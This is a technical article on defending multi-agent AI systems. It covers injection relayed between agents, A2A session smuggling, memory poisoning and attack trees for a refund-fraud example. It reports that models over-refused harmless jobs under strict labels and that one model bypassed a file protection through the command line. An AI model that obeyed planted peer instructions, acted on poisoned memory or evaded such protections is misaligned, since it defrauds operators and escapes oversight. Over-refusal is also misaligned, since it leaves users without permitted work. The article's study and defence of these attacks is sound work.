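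Limiting what agents could see helped, but less than one might hope. When each agent received only part of the earlier history, the copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the simple version often failed to get past the second agent. The attack fails in such a chain as soon as one agent drops the text. If each of four agents independently passed it on with probability 0.8, it would survive the chain 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. A shared transcript removes this protection because the last agent can read the original text directly.

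GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better at ignoring the injected text, but when it accepted the text, it copied that text more accurately and carried out the malicious task more competently.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. If I of N agents carry the text and a carrier passes it to an uninfected partner with probability p, the expected number of new carriers in a turn is

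p · I · (N − I) / (N − 1)

This is logistic growth, which is fast at first and slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers. Ten agents were all infected after 4.7 turns on average. If each agent meets one partner at a time, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so infecting all ten would take at least four turns.

But those results come from a version of the attack that also inflated the importance score agents use to choose which memories to retrieve. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. Agents in the town did not share a memory or a transcript, so a text that no agent retrieved could not spread. The support system's orchestrator, by contrast, receives every summary directly.

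### Two product cases

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack that relayed an instruction between agents in ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle requests from staff and customers. Its Now Assist agents can discover and call one another, and discovery was on by default. AppOmni's researchers placed an instruction in a field of an ordinary record that a user with few privileges could edit. When a more privileged employee later asked a harmless agent to process the record, that agent called a more capable one, which read or changed data that the instruction's author had no right to access. This was a confused deputy attack involving two agents, which acted with the privileges of the employee who had started the task. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation.

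In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack in which the attacker runs one of the agents. The agents communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for sending tasks between agents, including agents owned by different organisations. An A2A session can last for many turns, and the malicious agent used the turns between the original question and the final answer to slip in requests, a technique Unit 42 called session smuggling. In one demonstration, a remote research assistant got a financial assistant to reveal its conversation history and list of tools. In another, it led the financial assistant to buy shares that the user had not asked for. The attack relied on the trust that one agent placed in another during a long conversation, and Unit 42 did not present it as a flaw in the protocol itself.

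### What a signature proves

A common proposal is for agents to sign their messages. The sender's software holds a private key k and computes a signature s = Sign(k, m) for a message m. The receiver's software runs Verify(K, m, s) with the matching public key K, which anyone may know. The check passes only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message, so a pass proves who sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

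Signing messages is the right control against an attacker on the channel. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes an "agent-in-the-middle" who intercepts and changes the messages agents send each other, without taking over any agent. If the refund agent's software verified the orchestrator's signature, an altered request would fail the check. The attacker could still resend an old, genuine request, so the signed text should also name its recipient and contain a value that the software accepts only once.

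Signing messages does not protect against a sender that has been deceived. The intake agent's software signs whatever its model produces, so if a hostile email controls what the model writes in a summary, the signature is still valid. In the terms of Biba's rule, a signature identifies the writer but does not change the writer's integrity label. It also cannot show that the claim is true or that the request falls within the task the user authorised.

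Signed provenance would give the receiver more information. The software that fills the intake agent's context window could include in the signed message a list of the emails it put there, so that the receiver can work out the label for itself. The list has to come from that software because a model under an attacker's influence could misreport what it has read. The list would also have to stay attached to the content. Han (2026) notes in *The Envelope Layer* that A2A carries the sender's identity in the header of the web request, not in the message body, and cites an analysis of the protocol that found identity getting lost along chains of delegation.

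### Labels that name the source

An easier measure is to tell the model in words where a message came from. Lee and Tiwari added a simple marker to every agent's output and found that the marker alone did not stop the attack from spreading, but helped considerably when combined with other defences. Han tested source labels in much more detail, on models from 2026.

The attacker in these experiments was a remote agent with a valid credential, so authentication would have let it in. It asked the target over A2A to install and then use a tool, which would open a channel back to the attacker and send out a decoy secret file. The targets were three agent programs (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes), each run with five models from Chinese developers. A weak label identified the message only as having arrived over A2A. A strong label also instructed the model to treat the message as untrusted, follow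 no instructions in it and disclose no secrets, and a statement in the system prompt reinforced these instructions. In some runs the attacker added a line claiming the message came directly from the user.

The table shows the share of runs in which the model complied with at least part of the request. Each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, attacker poses as the user |
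|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label, only a few sentences long, reduced the share of runs in which the decoy file got out from 73% to 18% in OpenClaw and from 68% to 2% in Claude Code. One forged line undid much of the benefit in Claude Code and Hermes, while the small drop in OpenClaw could have been due to chance. Han explains that a label naming a source is itself part of the content, so it doesn't prove where the content came from. Results also depended on the model. With the strong label and no forgery, two of the five models never complied with the request, while another complied in 62% of runs.

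The agent's memory of a similar task had a larger effect than the label. In a further 320 runs with one of the models, Han gave the agent a memory of how a similar task had gone. The model complied in 81% of runs when the memory recorded a success, 6% when it recorded a failure, and 40% when there was no memory. With Claude Code and the strong label, a remembered success raised compliance from 10% to 80%. These groups had only 20 runs each, but the results suggest that a label on a message may have little effect when the memory store contains a favourable note, which makes memory poisoning more attractive to an attacker.

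The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Han collected the unlabelled and labelled results on different days, and a smaller same-day comparison found a weaker benefit for the weak label, which could have been due to chance. That comparison did not include the strong label. Han tested only one family of attack and no adaptive attacker. The same model acted as the attacker and judged the outcomes, although people settled the cases where its two verdicts differed.

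The results also don't settle whether the gap that Lupinacci and colleagues reported has shrunk, because no condition had the user give the same command, and the five models tested did not include the commercial models that resisted prompt injection best in July 2026. The unlabelled runs do show that many recent models still carry out a hostile request from another agent. In Claude Code with the strong label, attackers did better with the forged line, which posed as the user, than by appearing as a peer. This is a hint about the gap, since it suggests that the authority a model gives a peer depends on what the model reads about peers in the rest of the context window.

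Labels can also block harmless requests from other agents. Han had remote agents ask for two harmless jobs, summarising a public file and registering a calculator tool, in 480 runs with three of the models. OpenClaw completed every one, with or without the strong label. In Claude Code with DeepSeek's model, registering the calculator succeeded in 95% of unlabelled runs but only 15% of labelled ones, mostly because the program's protection for sensitive files stopped the work. With GLM-5.3, the success rate fell from 100% to zero because the model refused every time. MiniMax's model kept completing the task, in several runs by using the command line to bypass the file protection. If a retailer put the same strong label on its orchestrator's messages, the refund agent might stop issuing refunds.

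## How does an attack enter shared memory, and how long does it last?

An attacker can also use memory poisoning, which means getting a false or malicious entry into a memory store that agents later consult. An agent normally reads a message once, but it may retrieve a stored entry in any number of later cases, without further effort from the attacker.

Suppose a stranger's email mentions, as if it were common knowledge, that broken kettles qualify for a full refund without review. The intake agent can no longer write to the memory store, but it summarises the email for the orchestrator, which saves the claim as a note on refund policy. Three weeks later, the stranger asks for a refund on a kettle that works. The attack has five stages, and a different component could detect it at each one.

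| Stage | In the support system | Component that could see it | How it looks there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The intake agent reads the email | The mail filter, and the software that fills the context window | One complaint among many |
| Write | The orchestrator saves the note | The program that handles writes to the store | An ordinary policy note |
| Storage | The note stays, and other notes may repeat it | The database, or a regular audit of its contents | One entry among thousands |
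| Retrieval | A search about broken kettles returns the note | The search program | A highly relevant result |
| Action | The orchestrator skips the reviewer and requests payment | The program that checks payments against sales records | A valid request for a real order |

The payment check would let this refund through, because the sales records do not show whether the kettle works.

### How often a poisoned entry gets through

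In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured most of these stages separately. They gave a single agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 93 sequences of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each task started with a fresh context window and whatever the agent's memory system retrieved. The researchers appended malicious text to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. They repeated the test with five open-source memory systems. A language model judged whether the text, or a reworded or partial version of it, was present at each stage.

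| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | The same, with tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The share of later tasks affected is the product of two rates:

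P(acted on) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on | retrieved)

For A-MEM this is 0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.21. The write stage stopped very little except in Mem0, where a model extracts facts from each session and drops much of the rest. Graphiti's advantage came at retrieval. In one banking run, its store held the malicious text word for word, but a search returned only short statements about relationships, which left the text out. An audit of the store alone would not have shown this advantage.

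For the last column, a second model rewrote the malicious text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs. This mainly raised the chance that the agent would act on what it retrieved, from 24% to 64% in Letta.

The tuned attacks also show why a test should continue past the first task. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's goal during the first, poisoned task in 4.3% of runs, and in at least one later task in 30.1%. Part of that gap exists because a run has several later tasks and only one first task.

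How long the effect lasts depends on the design of the memory. In longer sequences that mixed the four settings, the share of affected tasks fell between the first ten tasks after the poisoning and those after the 30th, except in Letta, where it stayed at about 15%. Letta keeps a core memory that goes into every context window, which probably explains the difference. But when the researchers first filled the store with around 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero. Memora's fell to 5.3% of later tasks, though 45.2% of runs still had at least one affected task. For a retailer that handles thousands of cases, the 45.2% figure matters more.

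### Why no single session's log shows the attack

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model, which sorts threats by the part of an agent system they target, also sorts them by the time between planting and harm. Chu defines four classes:

- T1: the harm occurs in the same model call, as when an email makes the intake agent write a false summary.
- T2: the planted text stays in the context and does harm later in the same session.
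- T3: the text goes into persistent memory in one session and does harm in another.
- T4: sessions do not bound the delay. Either behaviour drifts gradually with no identifiable malicious text, or someone has hidden a trigger in the model's weights or another supplied component.

If each customer's case is a session, the kettle note belongs to T3. The log from the day the note arrives contains an email, a summary and a saved note, while the log from the day it does harm contains a search, a relevant note and a payment. Chu points out that both logs look normal and that neither session contains evidence of the other event.

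To trace a disputed refund back to the note, and the note back to the email, an investigator needs the software to give each memory entry an identifier and to log that identifier when an agent writes the entry and whenever a search returns it. The trace fails if the retailer deletes its logs after two weeks, because the note was written three weeks before the refund.

Some entries do nothing until a particular subject comes up. In what *Hidden in Memory* calls sleeper memory poisoning, a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a fabricated memory about its user, which can lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations. Sleeper entries belong to T3 under Chu's rules for classifying papers, which reserve T4 for weights, training data and gradual drift, although his general wording for T4 mentions arbitrary triggers. Placing them in T3 makes practical sense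 because an audit of the memory store can find them.

Researchers at the University of Calgary studied attacks on agents with memory in 2,614 simulated multi-step trajectories. One of them describes the work in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security News Wire). The four attack types were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps and became apparent only in later interactions. This finding is about when attacks become visible, not how often they succeed. The article explains the attacks using one agent with its own notebook, so it provides little evidence about how they spread through a shared store.

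### What access the attacker needs

Early attacks assumed an attacker who could write to the store. *AgentPoison* (2024), tested on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models, planted malicious examples and searched for a trigger, a short phrase that would make the agent retrieve them. The search favoured phrases that moved a query's vector away from the clusters of ordinary entries, kept the triggered queries close together, and still read naturally. Queries without the phrase would retrieve normal entries, so the store would seem to work normally in everyday use. Someone has to put the phrase in a query. An attacker who can email the support address could do this himself, provided the intake agent's summary kept the phrase.

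*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) removed the need for write access with MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and the agent's visible answers. In the version that targets medical records, the attacker asks a legitimate question and adds a claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number, along with intermediate reasoning that leads the agent to the false association. The agent saves the exchange as an example for later use. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, until the stored record is short and plausible. Chu gives the injection success rate as 98.2%, which measures how often malicious records got into memory, not how often they caused harm.

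In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) tested how well MINJA works in a store that already contains honest records. They used one health-record agent whose memory all of a hospital's staff would share, and tried 50 wordings of an attack on one pair of patient numbers. The table shows how often the agent answered with the wrong patient's data.

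| Contents of the store | Records retrieved per query | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty before the attack | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest records, two about the patient | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| The same six records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| The same six records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

(The last two rows also used four attack queries instead of two, but that change alone made no significant difference.)

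Legitimate records displaced the false one from the search results, but it reappeared when the agent retrieved more records. Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but six records are too few to support that. The false record competes mainly with others that resemble the query, so a new patient with no history might be nearly as exposed as in the empty store. Their agent also measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so the results may not apply to a vector database. The injection figures are less useful because the paper describes them as measuring retrieval for one model and acceptance into memory for the other.

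*New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack from July 2026 in which a single email can make a personal assistant save a false fact about its user without mentioning it in the reply. Researchers trained a model to write these emails and counted an attack as successful only if the false fact also changed the assistant's behaviour in a later session. Across 56 new test cases, the attack worked in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when the agent was working in the background, and in 71.4% of runs against an agent built on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

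MemGhost usually targeted core files that the software loads in every session, so its false facts did not have to be retrieved ahead of true ones. It still succeeded more than 80% of the time with a vector store, which is a reason not to rely on accurate notes to dilute a poisoned one. However, every test began with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter, and success was generally lower when the user could see the reply.

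These experiments are more informative about memory shared between people than between agents. MINJA and the health-record study each involve one agent that serves several users from one memory store, so one user's entry can harm another. MemGhost and the tests by Yang and colleagues involve single agents. None of them measures how a poisoned note spreads among agents like the retailer's five.

### MemoryTrap

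In 2026 Cisco described a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco researcher Idan Habler calls it MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. Claude Code kept notes in MEMORY.md files and loaded their first 200 lines into the system prompt, where the model treated them as highly authoritative.

The attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a code repository that contains a malicious package. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. An installation script then runs with the user's permissions and makes three changes:

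1. It overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine.
2. It adds a hook, a command that runs before every prompt and puts its output in the context window.
3. It changes the user's command-line settings so that memory comes back on at each launch, even if the user had turned it off.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the agent followed it on every prompt. In a second demonstration, the poisoned agent recommended storing a secret access key directly in a shared source file and gave no security warning. The script, rather than the model, wrote the instructions to memory, so a filter on the agent's own memory writes would not have caught them.

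Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which reduces a poisoned note's authority. Scripts that run as the user can still edit memory. Anthropic told Cisco that it considers both the machine's user and such scripts fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. The equivalent for a support system would be trusting anyone with an administrator's password, which is reasonable only if outsiders can't get their code to run with that password.

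In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler says that one poisoned object can spread across sessions, users and subagents (agents that a main agent starts for part of a task). Cisco's demonstration supports the claim about sessions, since the changes survived reboots and reached every project on one user's machine. Spread to other users and subagents is an inference from how such systems share context, and Cisco reports no measurements of it.

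### Controls on the store

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of defences. Its benchmark tests ten models and three types of memory on 1,227 cases. Some attacks use a single false entry. Others split a false claim into fragments that seem harmless individually, such as "orders starting with K are replacements" and "replacements need no review". A third group uses dormant entries, which matter only in a certain context. The table gives the share of poisoned runs in which the model produced the attacker's answer, and the share of correct answers without an attack.

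| Defence | Single entry | Fragments | Dormant entry | All attacks | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Weighting entries by source at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
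| Language model as judge before writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Source weighting, unusual-entry filter and consistency check together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The checks before writing help most, but they examine one entry at a time and miss harm that depends on other entries or on a later context. False alarms seem to do little harm here, since accuracy without an attack fell by less than one percentage point. However, this measure is indirect, because it would not count the loss of a legitimate note that no task needed. One older method, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, reduced accuracy to 61.3% and stopped almost no attacks. The cases were also fixed in advance, so no attacker adjusted to a defence.

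Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. Gao and colleagues report somewhat better results with a small classifier trained to detect injected instructions, which reduced the overall attack success rate to 27.7%, although 35.1% of dormant attacks still worked.

Restricting who may write to shared memory is the most direct control. Dash and colleagues found that agents designed to write and retrieve memory more aggressively were easier to exploit. The retailer could reserve policy notes for a program that copies them from its own policy documents, and let agents write only case notes. The stranger's sentence could then enter the store only as something a customer had said. It might still mislead an agent that retrieved it, since the restriction doesn't ensure that a note is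 true.

Separate stores limit who a false note can harm. If each customer had a separate store, a stranger's email could not affect another customer's case. It could still support the stranger's own fraudulent refund, and a false recall notice from the web would probably go into a product store that every case uses. Separate stores also lose the benefit of sharing. Sunil and colleagues describe the hospital's shared memory as necessary because one clinician's queries help the others. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues compared shared with separate stores, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

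A provenance field records where an entry came from, but it has no effect until a program uses it. The closest thing to a test of such use is the source weighting in the table, which ranks entries partly by how reliable their source seems. It worked well against attacks split into fragments, probably because they fail if even one necessary fragment drops out of the results, but it barely affected single-entry attacks. A stricter rule could keep any note that came from a customer's email out of decisions about refund policy, however well it matched the search. For that rule to work, the field has to record the original email, because "written by the orchestrator" would be accurate for the kettle note but would not show that it came from a customer.

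Expiry limits how long a planted note remains usable, although the attacker can send the email again. Sunil and colleagues included it in their defence by reducing an entry's trust as it aged, but their experiments did not test it. In one run the system stored nothing that could age, and in the other every stored entry had a perfect score and none fell below the cut-off. Expiry also removes legitimate notes, and it fails if a new summary of an old note gets a fresh date. To prevent this, a summary should expire no later than its earliest-expiring source.

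Those perfect scores came from a risk-scoring system. The security company Forcepoint also recommends this kind of control, and according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, it suggests that the software reject high-risk entries, quarantine them, mark them as untrusted or ask the user to confirm them. But in tests by Sunil and colleagues, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including honest ones, when GPT-4o mini was both the agent and its guard. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. It made these errors even though it compared answers with the data set's correct labels, which a working hospital would not have.

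Agreement among entries is another possible signal. A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence, compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to and treats the one that disagrees as suspect. Sunil and colleagues object that it needs direct access to the memory, which customers of a commercial service may not have. It also needs several entries on the same point. If the store has only one note about refunds for kettles, there is nothing to compare it with. An attacker who plants five similar notes could also make a genuine one look like the exception. Removing duplicates helps a little. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) observes that Zombie Agents, an earlier attack, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

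Some detectors run only when an agent uses the entry. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that in one type of agent, attacks that sent data out had to call the memory tool before the email tool, which other sessions rarely did. In the support system, every legitimate refund also follows a memory search, so this signal would flag them all.

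*DriftGuard* (2026) instead estimates how much a retrieved memory causes the agent's behaviour to drift. The analysis by Gao and colleagues shows how such an estimate can work. Let r be the response with all the retrieved entries, r₋ᵢ the response without entry i, and d a measure of how much two responses differ. The influence of entry i is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

If the false refund rule alone causes the payment, removing it changes the response and Δᵢ is large. If two notes make the same false claim, removing only one changes nothing, so each has an influence near zero, and the effect appears only when both are removed. Testing every pair among ten retrieved notes requires 45 more responses for each decision, so a retailer might use the method only for large refunds.

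### Why deleting the entry may not be enough

Removing poisoned entries usually corrects the responses they corrupted. When Gao and colleagues withheld a single poisoned entry from retrieval, 95.7% of the corrupted responses became correct. The figure was 88.9% for fragments and 92.2% for dormant entries. But they had planted the entries themselves, so they knew which ones to remove.

As agents use a memory store, they copy the content of a poisoned entry into new entries. Suppose the orchestrator follows the false refund rule and then saves a note that it "refunded a broken kettle without review, in line with policy". Deleting the rule later does not delete this note, and the next search may return it as a precedent. The note is also more convincing than the rule because it describes something the retailer really did.

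Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. With the attack's original wording, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included an entry created or altered after the first poisoned session. With tuned wording, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the first entry on the day it arrived would have prevented many of these copies, so the figures apply to attacks discovered late. They may be too low for some designs, because the benchmark left retrieved memories out of the record it saved after each task. A system that saves whole transcripts would save another copy of the poisoned text each time it retrieved it.

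To find the copies, the software needs to record which entries each new one drew on. Starting from the bad entry e, a program can then collect everything derived from it:

D₀ = {e}, and Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ together with every entry that drew on something in Dₙ

The process stops when it finds nothing new. Like integrity labels, it tends to spread too far. A sound note about a toaster counts as a descendant of the kettle rule if the rule happened to be in the context window when an agent wrote the note. Quarantine is therefore better than immediate deletion, since a person can release the notes that prove to be sound.

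The clean-up also has to cover more than the memory store. In Cisco's demonstration, erasing the poisoned MEMORY.md files would not have removed the hook, which would have kept adding the attacker's text to every prompt. The retailer could restore a copy of the whole system from before the email arrived, but it would lose three weeks of legitimate notes unless it could rebuild them from the original emails and sales records. It would also have to leave the stranger's email out of the rebuild, or the orchestrator might save the same false rule again.

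## How is an attack tree built for such a system, and what do its numbers mean?

The stranger's email could produce a refund through a message to the orchestrator or through a false rule in the memory store. An attack tree puts both routes on one diagram, showing which steps they share and where one control would affect both. Schneier's 1999 article describes how to build one. The team writes the attacker's goal at the top and every way of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down the same way until the steps need no further explanation. Someone else then looks for missing attacks, and the team may repeat the process for months.

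### AND, OR and sequential AND

An attacker needs to complete only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node. A sequential AND node also requires the steps to happen in a set order. For example, a false note has to be in the store before an agent can retrieve it.

Schneier first marks each lowest-level step as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any step below it is, and an AND node only if all of them are. A team can then replace these marks with costs. In his example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would become a threat of violence at $60,000, so the attacker's cost would rise by only $40,000.

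The usual rules for two steps with success probabilities p and q, and costs c and d, are:

| Join | Probability that the attack succeeds | Least cost |
|---|---|---|
| AND | p × q | c + d |
| OR | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | the smaller of c and d |
| Sequential AND | p × q, where q is the chance that the later step works once the earlier one has | c + d |

The probability rules for AND and OR assume that the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the other's chance of success. The OR rule also assumes that the attacker tries both alternatives. If the attacker can try only one, the best chance of success is the larger of p and q.

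*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gave the notation a formal meaning. A tree represents a set of attacks, each of which is a collection of lowest-level steps in no particular order. Two trees with different shapes are equivalent if they represent the same attacks. For example, "save a false rule, and either skip the reviewer or mislead it" describes the same two attacks as "save a false rule and skip the reviewer, or save a false rule and mislead the reviewer".

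A calculation should give the same answer for both shapes. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that it does if the order and grouping of steps do not matter and the rule for AND distributes over the rule for OR, as multiplication does over addition in a(b + c) = ab + ac. Least cost meets these conditions, because c + min(d, e) = min(c + d, c + e). The probability rules in the table are not distributive, so the two shapes can give different answers when two branches share a step.

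### A tree for the refund fraud

The attacker's goal is to make the retailer pay an unearned refund. This version of the support system includes the earlier repair, so the intake and research agents can no longer write to the store. The tree leaves out steps any attacker can take at will, such as emailing the refund request.

- The retailer pays an unearned refund (OR)
  - Through messages (sequential AND)
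    - The orchestrator receives a false claim (OR)
      - A hidden instruction in an email alters the intake agent's summary
      - An email lies about the kettle, and the intake agent reports the lie accurately
    - The reviewer approves the refund
    - The refund agent pays
  - Through memory (sequential AND)
    - The orchestrator saves a false refund rule
    - The reviewer fails to stop the refund (OR)
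      - The orchestrator follows the rule and skips the reviewer
      - The reviewer retrieves the rule and accepts it
    - The refund agent retrieves the rule and pays

Suppose a lie costs the attacker €5 of his time, a hidden instruction good enough to alter the summary costs €200 of trial and error, and a false rule costs €300. If the remaining steps cost nothing, the message branch costs €5, the memory branch costs €300 and the whole attack costs €5. A perfect defence against hidden instructions would not change that total. Schneier reached a similar conclusion about PGP, an email encryption program. An attacker could record the victim's keystrokes far more easily than he could break the encryption, so a longer key would hardly matter.

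The least cost of obtaining one refund does not show how often an attack succeeds or whether it can be reused. The reviewer may reject most lies, and the attacker has to tell a new one each time, while a single false rule might serve for dozens of refunds. To account for this reuse, the retailer could draw a separate tree for a goal such as "fifty unearned refunds in a month".

Attack-defence trees add controls to the diagram. A patent that Schneier filed in December 1996, before the 1999 article, already allowed nodes to represent defences. A control attached to a node blocks that step unless the attacker can get round it, and the workaround can be added as a new attack node below the control. If an attack step would work with probability p without the control, and the control independently stops it with probability d, the step succeeds with probability p(1 − d).

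| Step in the refund tree | Control attached to it | A way round the control |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction alters the summary | The intake agent may send only an order number and a reason from a fixed list | Get the agent to choose a false reason from the list |
| An email lies about the kettle | The customer must return the kettle before the retailer pays | Return a different kettle that is broken |
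| The orchestrator saves a false refund rule | Only a program that copies the retailer's own policy documents may write policy notes | Get the same sentence saved as a case note |
| The orchestrator skips the reviewer | The payment program requires a record of the reviewer's approval | Mislead the reviewer as well |
| The refund agent pays | The payment program checks the request against the sales records | Buy a kettle first, so that the order is genuine |

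### One false entry and two mistaken agents

Shared memory makes the probability rules easy to misuse. In an illustrative example, a false entry gets into the store with probability 0.2. If it is there, the reviewer and the refund agent each independently accept it with probability 0.5. If it is not there, neither makes a mistake.

Each agent therefore fails in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. A team that tested the agents separately might draw one branch for the reviewer's failure and another for the refund agent's, join them with AND, and multiply 0.1 by 0.1. It would expect both to fail in 1% of cases. The correct calculation is

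P(both fail) = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

so both fail in 5% of cases. The team's mistake was to count the false entry twice, as if the attacker had to plant one for each agent. Whenever the reviewer has failed, the entry must be in the store, so the refund agent's chance of failing is 50%, not 10%. The reviewer halves the number of fraudulent refunds, whereas the faulty calculation credits it with preventing nine out of ten.

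The error gets worse as poisoning becomes rarer. If s is the probability that the false entry is in the store, the faulty calculation multiplies by s twice instead of once, so its answer is too small by a factor of 1/s. If s = 0.02 and each agent fails 1% of the time, the faulty answer is 0.01% and the correct answer is 0.5%, fifty times higher. A team that has worked hard to keep false entries out is therefore the most likely to overestimate how much its reviewer reduces the risk.

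At an OR node, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. With the original numbers, the chance that at least one agent fails is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 15%, but treating the failures as independent gives 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A tree with both kinds of node can contain errors in both directions, so a team cannot fix it by adding a safety margin to the final figure.

One remedy is to draw the false entry as a single node that feeds both agents' branches. The diagram is then no longer strictly a tree, but it shows that one event affects both agents. The calculation must also count that event only once. Mauw and Oostdijk let branches share a node too, but in their system this means that the attacker performs the step more than once. That is right for an attack that needs two bribes but wrong for a stored note, because a single write is enough to reach every agent that later reads the note.

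To count the entry once, the team can evaluate the tree separately with the entry in the store and without it, then weight the two results by 0.2 and 0.8 and add them. The number of cases doubles with each shared node, so ten shared nodes would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

Another remedy is to list the smallest sets of steps that suffice for the attack. A set names each step once, however many branches the step appears in. Suppose that the orchestrator might also follow the false rule and skip the reviewer, again with probability 0.5 and independently of the other steps. Two sets now suffice:

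- the orchestrator saves the rule, the reviewer accepts it, and the refund agent pays
- the orchestrator saves the rule and skips the reviewer, and the refund agent pays

Each set has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Adding them would count twice the cases in which every step in both sets occurs, so the team subtracts those:

0.05 + 0.05 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075

The result is 7.5%. Treating the two sets as independent would give 9.75%, which is too high because both sets include the saved rule and the payment.

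Both remedies still assume that the reviewer and the refund agent judge a false entry independently after reading it. If both agents run on the same model, that assumption may also be wrong, and they would fail together even more often.

### Scores borrowed from known software flaws

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant. The assistant's orchestrator plans tasks, calls outside tools, keeps short-term memory and sends requests to a language model that can draw on patients' records. The trees cover three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to them. Most attack paths are a sequential AND of a precondition that gets the attacker into position and an execution step that does the harm.

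The numbers are exploitability scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The formula is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors depend on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to act. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a published flaw that seemed comparable and used its factors. An OR node gets the highest score below it, and both kinds of AND node get the lowest. The severity of the harm is included only at the goal.

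One branch covers attacks on the orchestrator. Its preconditions are weak authentication, missing integrity checks and unvalidated shared context. Its execution steps include memory poisoning and injected tasks. The overall score, out of 10, combines the attack path's exploitability with the severity of the harm. The table shows how different groups of controls changed the scores.

| Controls | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path | Overall score |
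|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Authenticated connections, separate contexts and restricted writes | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| The same, plus signed orchestration files | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Lists of allowed tasks, checks on their order, integrity checks on context, and signed responses | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| All of the above | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

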